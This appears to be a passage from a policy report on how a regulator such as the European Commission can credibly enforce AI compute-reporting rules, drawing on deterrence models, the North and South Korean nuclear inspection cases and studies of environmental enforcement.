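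In Treisman's basic model, this strategy requires developers to believe from the start that the regulator is more likely to be strong than weak. The Commission may not have that advantage, because it has never fined a developer of general-purpose models. Treisman also acknowledges that giving way makes no sense if fighting strengthens the winner. A first court victory could strengthen the Commission by settling what Article 52 requires and making later cases easier. Overlooking the first clear breach would then save less than it appears to.

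### Taking the decision away from the regulator

A legislature can make punishment more certain by leaving the regulator less to decide after a breach. New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement already grows by the day, though slowly. With an automatic fine of €100,000 a day, a developer would pay €500,000 for a notification five days late and €36.5 million for one a year late. A late developer would always have a reason to file today rather than tomorrow. Most limited developers would comply to avoid these fines, but a determined one might treat them as an expense.

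An automatic severe sanction could deter determined developers too. The table uses the earlier version of the example, in which a developer loses 200 if its breach is punished, the accident rate is 1 per cent and 5 per cent of developers are determined.

| Per 10,000 developers | Regulator decides whether to punish | Every detected breach brings the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Determined developers that break the rule | 22 | 5, all by accident |
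| Limited developers punished for a mistake | 36 | 48 |
| Regulator's total loss | 2,350 | 1,300 |
| Limited developers' total loss from sanctions | 7,100 | 9,500 |

The automatic sanction saves the regulator about 1,050 but adds about 2,400 to the losses of honest developers. If the sanction is a fine, the public receives that money, so the law may still be worthwhile, but if it is an order to stop training, the work is lost. Legislators therefore have a better case for automatic fines than for automatic stop orders. A mandatory suspension that ended after an inspection would do less damage, but honest developers' losses would depend on how quickly the inspectors came.

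Courts may reject a penalty that ignores the circumstances. In *Urbán* (2012), a case about a lorry's driving records, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a Hungarian law that set the same fine for every breach of the record-keeping rules, however serious. An automatic fine for missing compute reports would be easier to defend if it varied with the length of the delay and the size of the training run, and if developers could ask for an exemption. But each exemption would give back to the regulator some of the discretion that an automatic fine is meant to remove. A published schedule of fines is a compromise, since EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own fining guidelines or explain why it has not.

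The legislature could also give the decision to someone less reluctant to punish. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that a government that can't resist the temptation to allow inflation may do better with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. An independent enforcement agency, for instance, would not have to consider trade relations with the United States. If imposing a sanction lowered this agency's payoff by only 5, its prior belief would already justify punishing every breach it detected, and limited developers would know it. The agency would also punish honest mistakes more often, and a court would still have to approve its reasons.

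### Penalties that start small

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes instead that a regulator start with persuasion and, if the firm does not cooperate, move up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking its licence. Most cases should end with the milder measures because firms know they could lose their licence if they keep refusing to cooperate. The firms that do face the severe sanction will have ignored several milder ones, and a court will accept it more readily in those cases than for a single late form.

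Small fines can also deter more than their size suggests. Economists had wondered why many firms obey environmental rules when inspections are rare and fines low. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarise Winston Harrington's 1988 model, in which the regulator rarely inspects firms it classes as cooperative and enforces the rules much more heavily on those it classes as non-cooperative. A firm that fails an inspection moves into the non-cooperative class and has to earn its way back.

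For example, suppose reporting costs a limited developer 2 each quarter, and the largest fine courts will accept for a missing report is 3. The regulator inspects 20 per cent of the lightly watched group each quarter. A developer that fails an inspection pays nothing but moves to the closely watched group, where the regulator inspects half the group each quarter and imposes the fine of 3 for every failure. A developer that passes an inspection there has a one-in-five chance of moving back.

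A closely watched developer that stays silent expects to pay 1.5 a quarter, less than the 2 that reporting costs. But reporting also gives it a 10 per cent chance of returning to the lightly watched group, where it could stay silent for five quarters on average before an inspector caught it. The return is worth about 6.7 to the developer, so the chance of it is worth 0.67, which is more than the extra 0.5 that reporting costs. The developer therefore reports for as long as the regulator watches it closely.

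In the long run, a developer spends two-thirds of its time in the closely watched group, so it reports two-thirds of the time. The regulator inspects an average of 40 per cent of developers each quarter. If the regulator spread the same inspections evenly and kept the same fine, the expected fine would be 1.2 and no developer would report.

Developers in the lightly watched group still break the rule in this example. They would stop if the burden of close supervision itself, in staff time and disruption, were more than 1 a quarter, because they would then do best to report from the start and avoid the closely watched group. The scheme is also gentler on honest mistakes than a severe sanction, since a limited developer that miscounts its FLOP only faces more inspections for a while.

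Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that a regulator can use fewer inspections by moving firms into the closely supervised group at random and releasing them only when an inspection finds them in compliance. In the example, the average share of developers inspected would fall from 40 to 33 per cent. But developers could then no longer avoid supervision by reporting on time, so its burden would give them no reason to do so.

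People may also respond less to such schemes than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. They explain the difference with a simple model of bounded rationality, in which people don't always make the best choice. Companies may calculate more carefully, but few will know the inspection rates as precisely as Harrington's model assumes.

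A regulator should also not be so lenient with first offenders that a first breach carries no risk. Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out that a credible threat against infrequent violators is fairly cheap to maintain, because the regulator seldom has to carry it out. In their study of the American Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when aimed at infrequent violators.

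Graduated penalties work best when a firm has to deal with the same regulator for many years. But a determined developer may need only one hidden run, which it could finish while the regulator was still sending warnings.

### How a milder option can embolden a developer

A regulator with more ways to respond may deter fewer breaches. Schram (2020) finds a similar effect between states in *When Deterrence Fails*. In his model, one state decides how much to invest in future military power, and a rival can accept this, go to war or use limited force to slow it down, which he calls hassling. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear reactor is one of his examples. The rising state doesn't know exactly how good its rival is at hassling, so it can't be sure how much investment will provoke a response.

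A state that gets better at hassling can embolden a rising rival, because a limited response becomes more likely and war less likely. In 1998, after Iraq had turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed its weapons facilities for four days. Schram suggests that Saddam Hussein may then have expected further limited strikes if he kept defying the Americans, and so took risks that ended in the invasion of 2003. This explanation fits the events, but nobody can observe what Saddam would have done if the Americans had been worse at limited strikes.

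A regulator could embolden a determined developer in the same way. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, as shown earlier, a determined developer complies if it expects the severe sanction every time. Now the regulator acquires the power to cap a developer's compute, and developers expect it to use this milder measure in half of the cases it detects. If a capped project is still worth 30, the developer expects

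0.2 × 120 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × (−50) = 16,

so it hides the run. Each time the regulator chose the cap, it might have a good reason, but the developer would not have started without that possibility.

A state that gets better at hassling can also become more predictable. When a rising state is unsure what will provoke a war, it may hold back to be safe. If it knows that its rival will almost certainly respond with limited force, it can choose the largest investment that will not lead to anything worse. A developer could learn the same thing from a published series of escalating penalties. The effect is smaller for a regulator, however, because the law already sets out its powers and courts expect it to use them consistently.

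The effect of a milder measure depends on what it replaces, which explains the apparent conflict with Yoder's argument for limited containment, described earlier. A cap helps if the regulator would otherwise have done nothing, but it can embolden a developer if the regulator would otherwise have stopped the project. A regulator that introduces caps for ambiguous cases should therefore keep the severe sanction for deliberate concealment and make that distinction clear beforehand.

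### Why a little more monitoring may not help

More monitoring should raise the chance of detection, but a developer that gets caught can change its methods and try again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect a firm's harmful conduct. After a sanction, the firm can pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because the law limits the size of sanctions, there are three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator first recognises it, or keeps redesigning.

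Suppose a developer gains 1 for every week it avoids reporting by splitting its training runs into pieces too small to report. Each time the regulator recognises the method, a fine and a new method together cost the developer 6. If recognition takes 20 weeks, the developer gains 20 and loses 6, so it carries on. If better software cuts this to 10 weeks, the developer gains 10 and loses 6, so it still avoids reporting every week, even though the regulator now has about five cases a year instead of two or three. The developer gives up only when recognition takes less than six weeks.

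Jin and colleagues also find this threshold in the regulator's investment. Below it, more monitoring can create work without reducing the harm. If AI also makes redesign cheaper for the firm, the threshold rises. In the example, a developer that could cut that cost from 6 to 3 would continue until recognition took less than three weeks.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate when people have to review what the software flags. A regulator that checks each of 100 honest clusters once a day will get 365 false alarms a year at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and about 37 at 0.1 per cent. A team that can investigate 60 alarms a year could keep up only at the lower rate.

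The model fits a firm's repeated conduct, such as splitting runs, better than a single dangerous project. Against such a project, regulators should invest most in methods that can detect a run before it ends.

A regulator that deters most breaches may also lose interest in looking for the rest. In the model of Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), monitoring also produces data the regulator wants, which keeps it vigilant and lowers the rate of violations. An AI Office that wanted to learn what normal training looks like would likewise have a reason to keep inspecting honest developers. This makes inspections more credible, but it gives the regulator no additional reason to punish the violations it finds.

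### Inspections that reveal too much

Developers may resist even effective monitoring because it can reveal more than whether they are complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that states often fail to agree on arms control for this reason. An agreement is possible only if some form of inspection can reveal enough to detect cheating without revealing too much that would help the other side attack. Schram cites their work on Saddam Hussein, who worried that inspectors would record where his weapons were and how many he had.

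The same trade-off could defeat a compute-reporting rule. Suppose an honest developer's European business is worth 20 to it. Electricity meters expose little, so they cost the developer only 1. But they catch only 60 per cent of hidden runs, and deterring determined developers takes about 71 per cent. Copying all the training records would catch 95 per cent, but possible leaks would cost the honest developer 30, so it would leave Europe. If inspectors instead read the records on the company's premises, and this catches 80 per cent of hidden runs and costs the honest developer only 5, it stays and determined developers are deterred.

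A regulator is less threatening than a rival army, and the law can punish officials who leak what they learn. The concern is more serious if the government inspecting a developer also supports a competitor, or if foreign spies could steal the regulator's records.

### Sparing developers that comply

Developers must also believe that compliance will protect them. In the running example, a limited developer complies only if the chance that the regulator will punish it anyway is below 48 per cent. A harsher penalty cannot replace this assurance. Increasing the penalty from 50 to 200 raises the limit only to 49.5 per cent, because the larger penalty also makes being wrongly punished worse.

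Cebul and colleagues emphasise that a target needs assurance that giving in will end the demands, and they argue that power makes this assurance harder to provide. A state that can easily carry out its threats can also easily make new demands after its target gives in. They think such a state therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its agreements and not pressing targets that have complied.

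A 2018 survey experiment with 1,028 Americans tested this. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others that it had demanded more.

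Greater Chinese power raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of the assurance by about 0.2. The stronger threat outweighed the weaker assurance, so greater power still made people less willing to resist. A record of restraint made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist and had no clear effect on how credible they found the threat, which suggests that a coercer can reassure its target without appearing weak. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, so the size of these effects may not carry over to companies and their lawyers.

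The Commission has offered developers a general assurance. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), it has indicated that it will focus on whether companies that signed its voluntary code of practice follow it, and that these companies can count on "increased trust". A developer deciding whether to report a training run would probably want to know more precisely what this means. The Commission could promise not to share compute figures with other agencies and to close routine notifications by a fixed date.

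Such promises would be most convincing in binding rules, since a new commissioner could abandon an informal policy. Otherwise, developers will judge them by how the Commission treats the first companies that report. If it answered an early, honest notification with a long list of unrelated demands, other developers might decide reporting was as risky as staying silent.

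## Evidence from arms inspections and environmental enforcement

No regulator has enforced a compute-reporting rule long enough to show whether developers react as these models predict. The closest evidence comes from nuclear inspectors and environmental agencies. Nuclear inspectors have investigated small discrepancies that might have concealed a dangerous project, but only a few such cases are well documented. Environmental agencies mostly deal with lesser harms, but they regulate enough firms for researchers to compare hundreds of them. None of this evidence concerns AI, so the comparisons with developers are this report's own.

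### North Korea's plutonium declaration

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration. North Korea joined in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. A month later the country declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

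Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and laboratory analysis can show whether the waste and the plutonium match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the findings began to contradict North Korea's account in July 1992. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, who led the agency, told the United Nations Security Council that the waste indicated undeclared plutonium, and that the declared plutonium indicated waste North Korea had not shown to inspectors. The analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

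Blix noted that states make many mistakes in their declarations and that closer investigation normally resolves them. Closer investigation did resolve some of North Korea's smaller discrepancies. When honest mistakes are this common, a first discrepancy should raise an inspector's suspicion only a little.

North Korea's next steps raised suspicion much further. In September 1992, its officials showed two visitors from the International Atomic Energy Agency a building they described as having one storey. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that looked like a store for nuclear waste. Other pictures showed that someone was covering a second site with earth, and had removed the road to it and planted trees.

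The IAEA asked to take samples at both sites. North Korea replied that they were military, and complained that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency offered to discuss how to protect military secrets, but North Korea refused. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond the usual places. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

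The Board based this finding on North Korea's refusal of access. It said the agency could not verify that North Korea had not used plutonium for weapons, but it did not claim that North Korea had done so.

### How the evidence disappeared

In May 1993 the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply (IAEA 2002) but imposed no penalty. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later allowed some inspections.

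The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) reports that North Korea began to unload the fuel from its reactor in May 1994. The inspectors wanted to set some of the fuel rods aside and measure them later, to check North Korea's claim that this was the reactor's original fuel. If it wasn't, North Korea might have taken plutonium from an earlier load. The agency proposed three ways of unloading the reactor that would have kept the measurements possible, and found no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. North Korea accepted none, and by early June the measurements had become permanently impossible. On 10 June the agency's Board suspended non-medical assistance to North Korea, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

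Rejecting those proposals was probably stronger evidence of bad intentions than closing the military sites. Any state may want to keep foreigners out of a military building, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for destroying the evidence when three harmless alternatives were available. A regulator investigating an unreported run could similarly begin by asking the developer to preserve its logs and every copy of the model. An honest developer would lose little by agreeing, since it would not yet have to reveal its trade secrets.

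The weak sanctions are evidence against the hope that fear of a later harm will make a severe threat credible. By June 1994 the IAEA had strong grounds for suspicion, and a North Korean bomb would have seriously harmed other countries. But a mild response is consistent with the threshold formula if punishing hurts the punisher enough. In the running example, even certainty would not justify a sanction that lowered the regulator's payoff by 150 instead of 20. A war in Korea could have devastated Seoul, which lies close to the border. In October 1994 the United States instead promised North Korea oil and two new reactors in return for a freeze of its plutonium programme.

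Inspectors monitored North Korea's nuclear freeze until the country ended their work on 31 December 2002, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007). The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but the UN Panel of Experts concluded in its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) that these had clearly not stopped the nuclear programme.

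A regulator has less to fear from an AI developer than from a state, because a developer has no army, but a developer can hide the evidence more easily. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A finished AI model fits on a few disks, and training it uses a lot of electricity but leaves no comparable waste. Once a training run has ended, a regulator therefore depends on whatever records someone kept.

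### South Korea's undeclared experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They produced only about 200 milligrams, but enriched some of it to 77 per cent uranium-235, far above the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) also describes about 154 kilograms of uranium metal from the 1980s and a 1982 experiment to separate plutonium. The fuel used in the experiment contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of what the agency considers enough for a bomb.

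After the disclosure, South Korea let inspectors interview scientists, take samples, examine records and seal equipment. On 26 November the Board of Governors concluded that the failure to report the work was a matter of serious concern (IAEA, 2004). But it noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign that the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's active cooperation. The Board did not declare South Korea non-compliant, refer it to the Security Council or impose a penalty.

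South Korea's cooperation began late. In 1997 the agency found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a reactor site in Seoul. When it asked about them in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. In December 2002 and April 2003 South Korea refused to let the agency visit its laser centre, and it kept claiming that the laser research involved no nuclear material. Even its declaration of August 2004 left out some of the uranium work, which the agency discovered only through its own checks.

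A stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, had taken effect in February 2004. It required South Korea to submit a broader declaration, and South Korea admitted the laser experiments when it did so. Its confession deserves less credit for that reason, as does OpenAI's report of an attack that was already public. The timing also suggests that stronger inspection powers can produce confessions, although the government said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004.

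An inspector could have correctly concluded from South Korea's refusals of access in 2002 and 2003 that it was hiding something, but nothing the agency had found by November 2004 established that it had an active weapons programme. A developer that refuses access may likewise be hiding a breach unrelated to any dangerous project.

South Korea also said that only the head of the institute had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. A large company may have a careless head office and a determined team, or an honest management unaware of what its engineers have run. A regulator would then have to establish whose intentions the breach revealed, whereas the models treat a developer as one player with one set of intentions.

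The nuclear inspectors found particles from the 1982 experiment fifteen years later. A compute regulator would lack this advantage because a training run leaves no such particles.

### Did cooperation earn the lighter treatment?

South Korea admitted its breaches and received a statement of concern, while North Korea refused access and was referred to the Security Council. The contrast fits the claim that a response can reveal more than the original breach, but two cases can't establish it because the countries differed in other ways. South Korea was an American ally, and its experiments were small and apparently over. The Board cited South Korea's cooperation, but also the quantities involved and the lack of any sign that the work was continuing, so it is unclear how much the cooperation mattered.

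Critics think politics explains the leniency. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) notes that the agency reported on South Korea and Iran in the same month. South Korea had enriched uranium to a level that the article considers sensible only for weapons. Iran had not, yet only Iran faced an open-ended investigation. The comparison is imperfect, since Iran was building a much larger enrichment programme. But AI developers who believe that a regulator favours companies from certain countries will expect less benefit from cooperating.

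### The cases that deterrence prevents

North Korea and South Korea both came to the inspectors' attention because they had broken the rules. States that followed the rules for fear of discovery are missing from the inspectors' files, just as developers that comply are missing from a regulator's files on breaches. This selection effect distorts what the files appear to show.

In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, Fearon explains how selection affects the evidence on military threats. In his model of a crisis, a challenger threatens a country, a defender responds with its own threat, the challenger acts or backs down, and the defender then fights or gives way. If both sides knew exactly how willing the other was to fight, the defender's threat would always fail, because a challenger that was going to back down would never have started. The defender's threat can work during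 a crisis only because challengers are unsure, so some probe and retreat when they meet resistance.

Suppose two regulators each supervise 95 limited developers and 5 determined ones. Nobody fears the first regulator, so all 100 developers skip their reports. When it orders them to file, the limited developers obey and the determined ones refuse, so its orders work 95 per cent of the time. The limited developers fear the second regulator, so they report from the start. Only the five determined developers skip their reports, and all five refuse the order to file, so this regulator's orders never work even though it has prevented 95 breaches.

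Fearon derives two less obvious predictions. When a defender visibly cares a great deal about an issue, only very determined challengers will challenge it on that issue, so its threats during a crisis are more likely to fail. When a defender is visibly strong, challengers tend to choose issues that it may not care about, and they are more likely to back down when it turns out to care. He tested his hypotheses on 58 crises, using data collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. The results agreed with most of the hypotheses, although one variable behaved unexpectedly. The sample is small, so the test is encouraging but not decisive.

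The second prediction means that a compute regulator would learn little about hidden clusters from easily winning disputes over late forms. Developers may have chosen to test the regulator on late forms because they doubted that it cared about lateness. The first prediction means that if one developer defied the regulator by hiding a cluster, this would not prove that severe penalties are useless.

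Selection can also make small breaches look more suspicious than they are. North Korea's discrepancy became famous because North Korea never explained it. According to Blix, inspectors usually resolve such discrepancies, and few people outside the agency hear of them. A regulator that learned only from famous cases would overestimate how often a small error conceals a serious project. To avoid both mistakes, it needs data on both compliant and noncompliant firms.

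### How one fine affected other mills

Large American paper mills provide such data because they must report their water pollution every month. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 mills supervised by 23 authorities, using records from 1988 to 1996. They examined whether violations became less common after a fine, both at the fined mill and at other mills in the same state.

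| Measure | Number in the sample | Estimated effect in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 24 | About two-thirds fewer violations across the state |
| Formal order or notice without a fine | 44 | None detected |
| Inspection | 2,132 | Fewer violations, but a much smaller effect than a fine |

Almost all of a fine's effect came from its influence on all the mills in the state. An additional fine reduced the statewide probability of a violation by about 64 per cent in the first year and 27 per cent in the second. Shimshack and Ward did not find a statistically significant further effect on the mill that had paid. This is good evidence that punishing one firm changes what others expect, even though the authorities imposed only 24 fines in a period with 423 violations.

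The existence of a fine mattered more than its size. A 1 per cent larger fine was associated with a 0.11 per cent lower probability of violation, so doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about 7 per cent. This estimate assumes one smooth relationship across fines from $500 to $600,000, so it may be wrong at the extremes. The result still suggests that the European Commission might gain more from issuing its first fine for a missing notification than from raising the legal maximum.

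Regulators often act after a period of unusually many violations, but the drop after a fine was probably not just a return to normal. Unusually high violation rates generally faded within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that an authority became stricter in other ways at the same time. The mills also measured their own pollution, so a fine could have led them to underreport it. Shimshack and Ward tested for this and found no significant difference in the violations mills reported with and without an inspector present.

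A compute-reporting rule differs from these pollution limits in ways that could weaken the effect. Shimshack and Ward excluded penalties for paperwork and reporting errors, so their results do not show how firms respond to a fine for a missing report. They also consider truly accidental pollution violations unusual, but developers can easily miscount FLOP. A determined developer may also need only one training run, whereas a mill produces the same kind of waste every month.

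Formal orders and notices had no detected effect, which is a warning for a regulator that relies on dialogue. But the sample contained only 44 of them, too few to prove that they are useless. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply*, studied paper mills in the 1980s and found that those owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. Leading AI developers are also large firms, so inspections without further consequences may have little effect on them.

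### Extra inspections in Gujarat

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) tested the effect of inspections alone. They worked with the state's pollution control board, which can close a factory or cut off its utilities. According to J-PAL's project summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 industrial plants to extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group received at least one inspection early in the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not direct these extra inspections towards the plants it suspected most.

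Inspections rose from about two to four a year, according to preliminary results from 3ie (2019), which funds such evaluations. Inspectors found more violations and threatened more plants with closure, but the plants improved their compliance only slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the legal limit.

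The board seldom used its harshest penalties on plants that were not extreme polluters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) used data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator to estimate that the costs of regulation fell largely on extremely polluting plants. In the published version, they attribute the weak effect of the extra inspections to poor targeting. The two explanations are consistent, because inspectors who visit plants at random will rarely find one that pollutes enough for the board to close it.

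An invented example shows why doubling the inspections could achieve so little. Suppose a plant saves $10,000 a year by not treating its waste, and each citation costs it $200 in staff time. Two extra citations raise its annual loss from $400 to $800, still far too little to make it treat the waste. The threat of closure would be enough if the plant believed it, but a moderate polluter has little reason to.

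The experiment supports the claim that a severe penalty for a small breach is hard to believe. It also weakens the idea that more detection alone will deter breaches, because a developer that expects only a letter about a late notification will not care much whether the regulator notices.

The results also support giving inspectors some freedom to choose which plants to inspect. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Under the usual system, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. This suggests that a compute regulator with useful tips or electricity data should use them to target its searches for undeclared clusters instead of spreading the searches evenly. The finding concerns the choice of whom to inspect, so it is not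 a direct argument against automatic fines.

Targeting the harshest penalty would be harder in one respect for a compute regulator than for an environmental one, because the size of a breach is a weaker sign of how serious it is. A plant that emits five times the legal limit is clearly a serious polluter, but a training run at five times the reporting threshold may produce a harmless model.

A related experiment in Gujarat changed the incentives of private auditors. Plants had previously chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The reform assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their measurements. Greenstone (2013) reports that pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants. Water pollution fell more than air pollution, and the board was much more likely to punish violations of water standards. Accurate information therefore seems to have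 helped most where a serious penalty could follow. When Illinois begins its audits of large AI developers, who selects and pays the auditors will probably matter.

### Firms that report their own violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, it can waive the punitive part of a fine but still recover what the company gained from the violation. This resembles the discount for confession that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, although the agency can be more generous than their theory requires.

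Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's study of the policy, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these companies less afterwards, and Toffel and Short conclude that the improvement justified the reduced inspections.

The finding supports the claim that a voluntary report is evidence of a limited developer. It does not show that reporting makes a company behave better, since companies that already planned to improve may have been more willing to report. A regulator that only wants to know which developers to trust can use the signal whether or not reporting changes behavior. But if the regulator persuaded or forced more developers to report, they might be less trustworthy than those that reported on their own initiative.

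Voluntary reports also seem to depend on the threat of enforcement. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures. South Korea's declaration also came when the authority was already paying attention. If a regulator stopped inspecting because companies had become honest, it might soon receive fewer honest reports.

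Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that typical disclosures under the policy concerned relatively minor matters such as reporting and record-keeping. The evidence is therefore more relevant to late compute notifications, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone would confess to a dangerous project.

If regulators inspect companies less after a confession, a determined developer could abuse the policy by reporting a trivial counting error to draw less attention to a hidden run. A compute regulator could instead reward a confession with a smaller fine and still inspect the developer as often as before.
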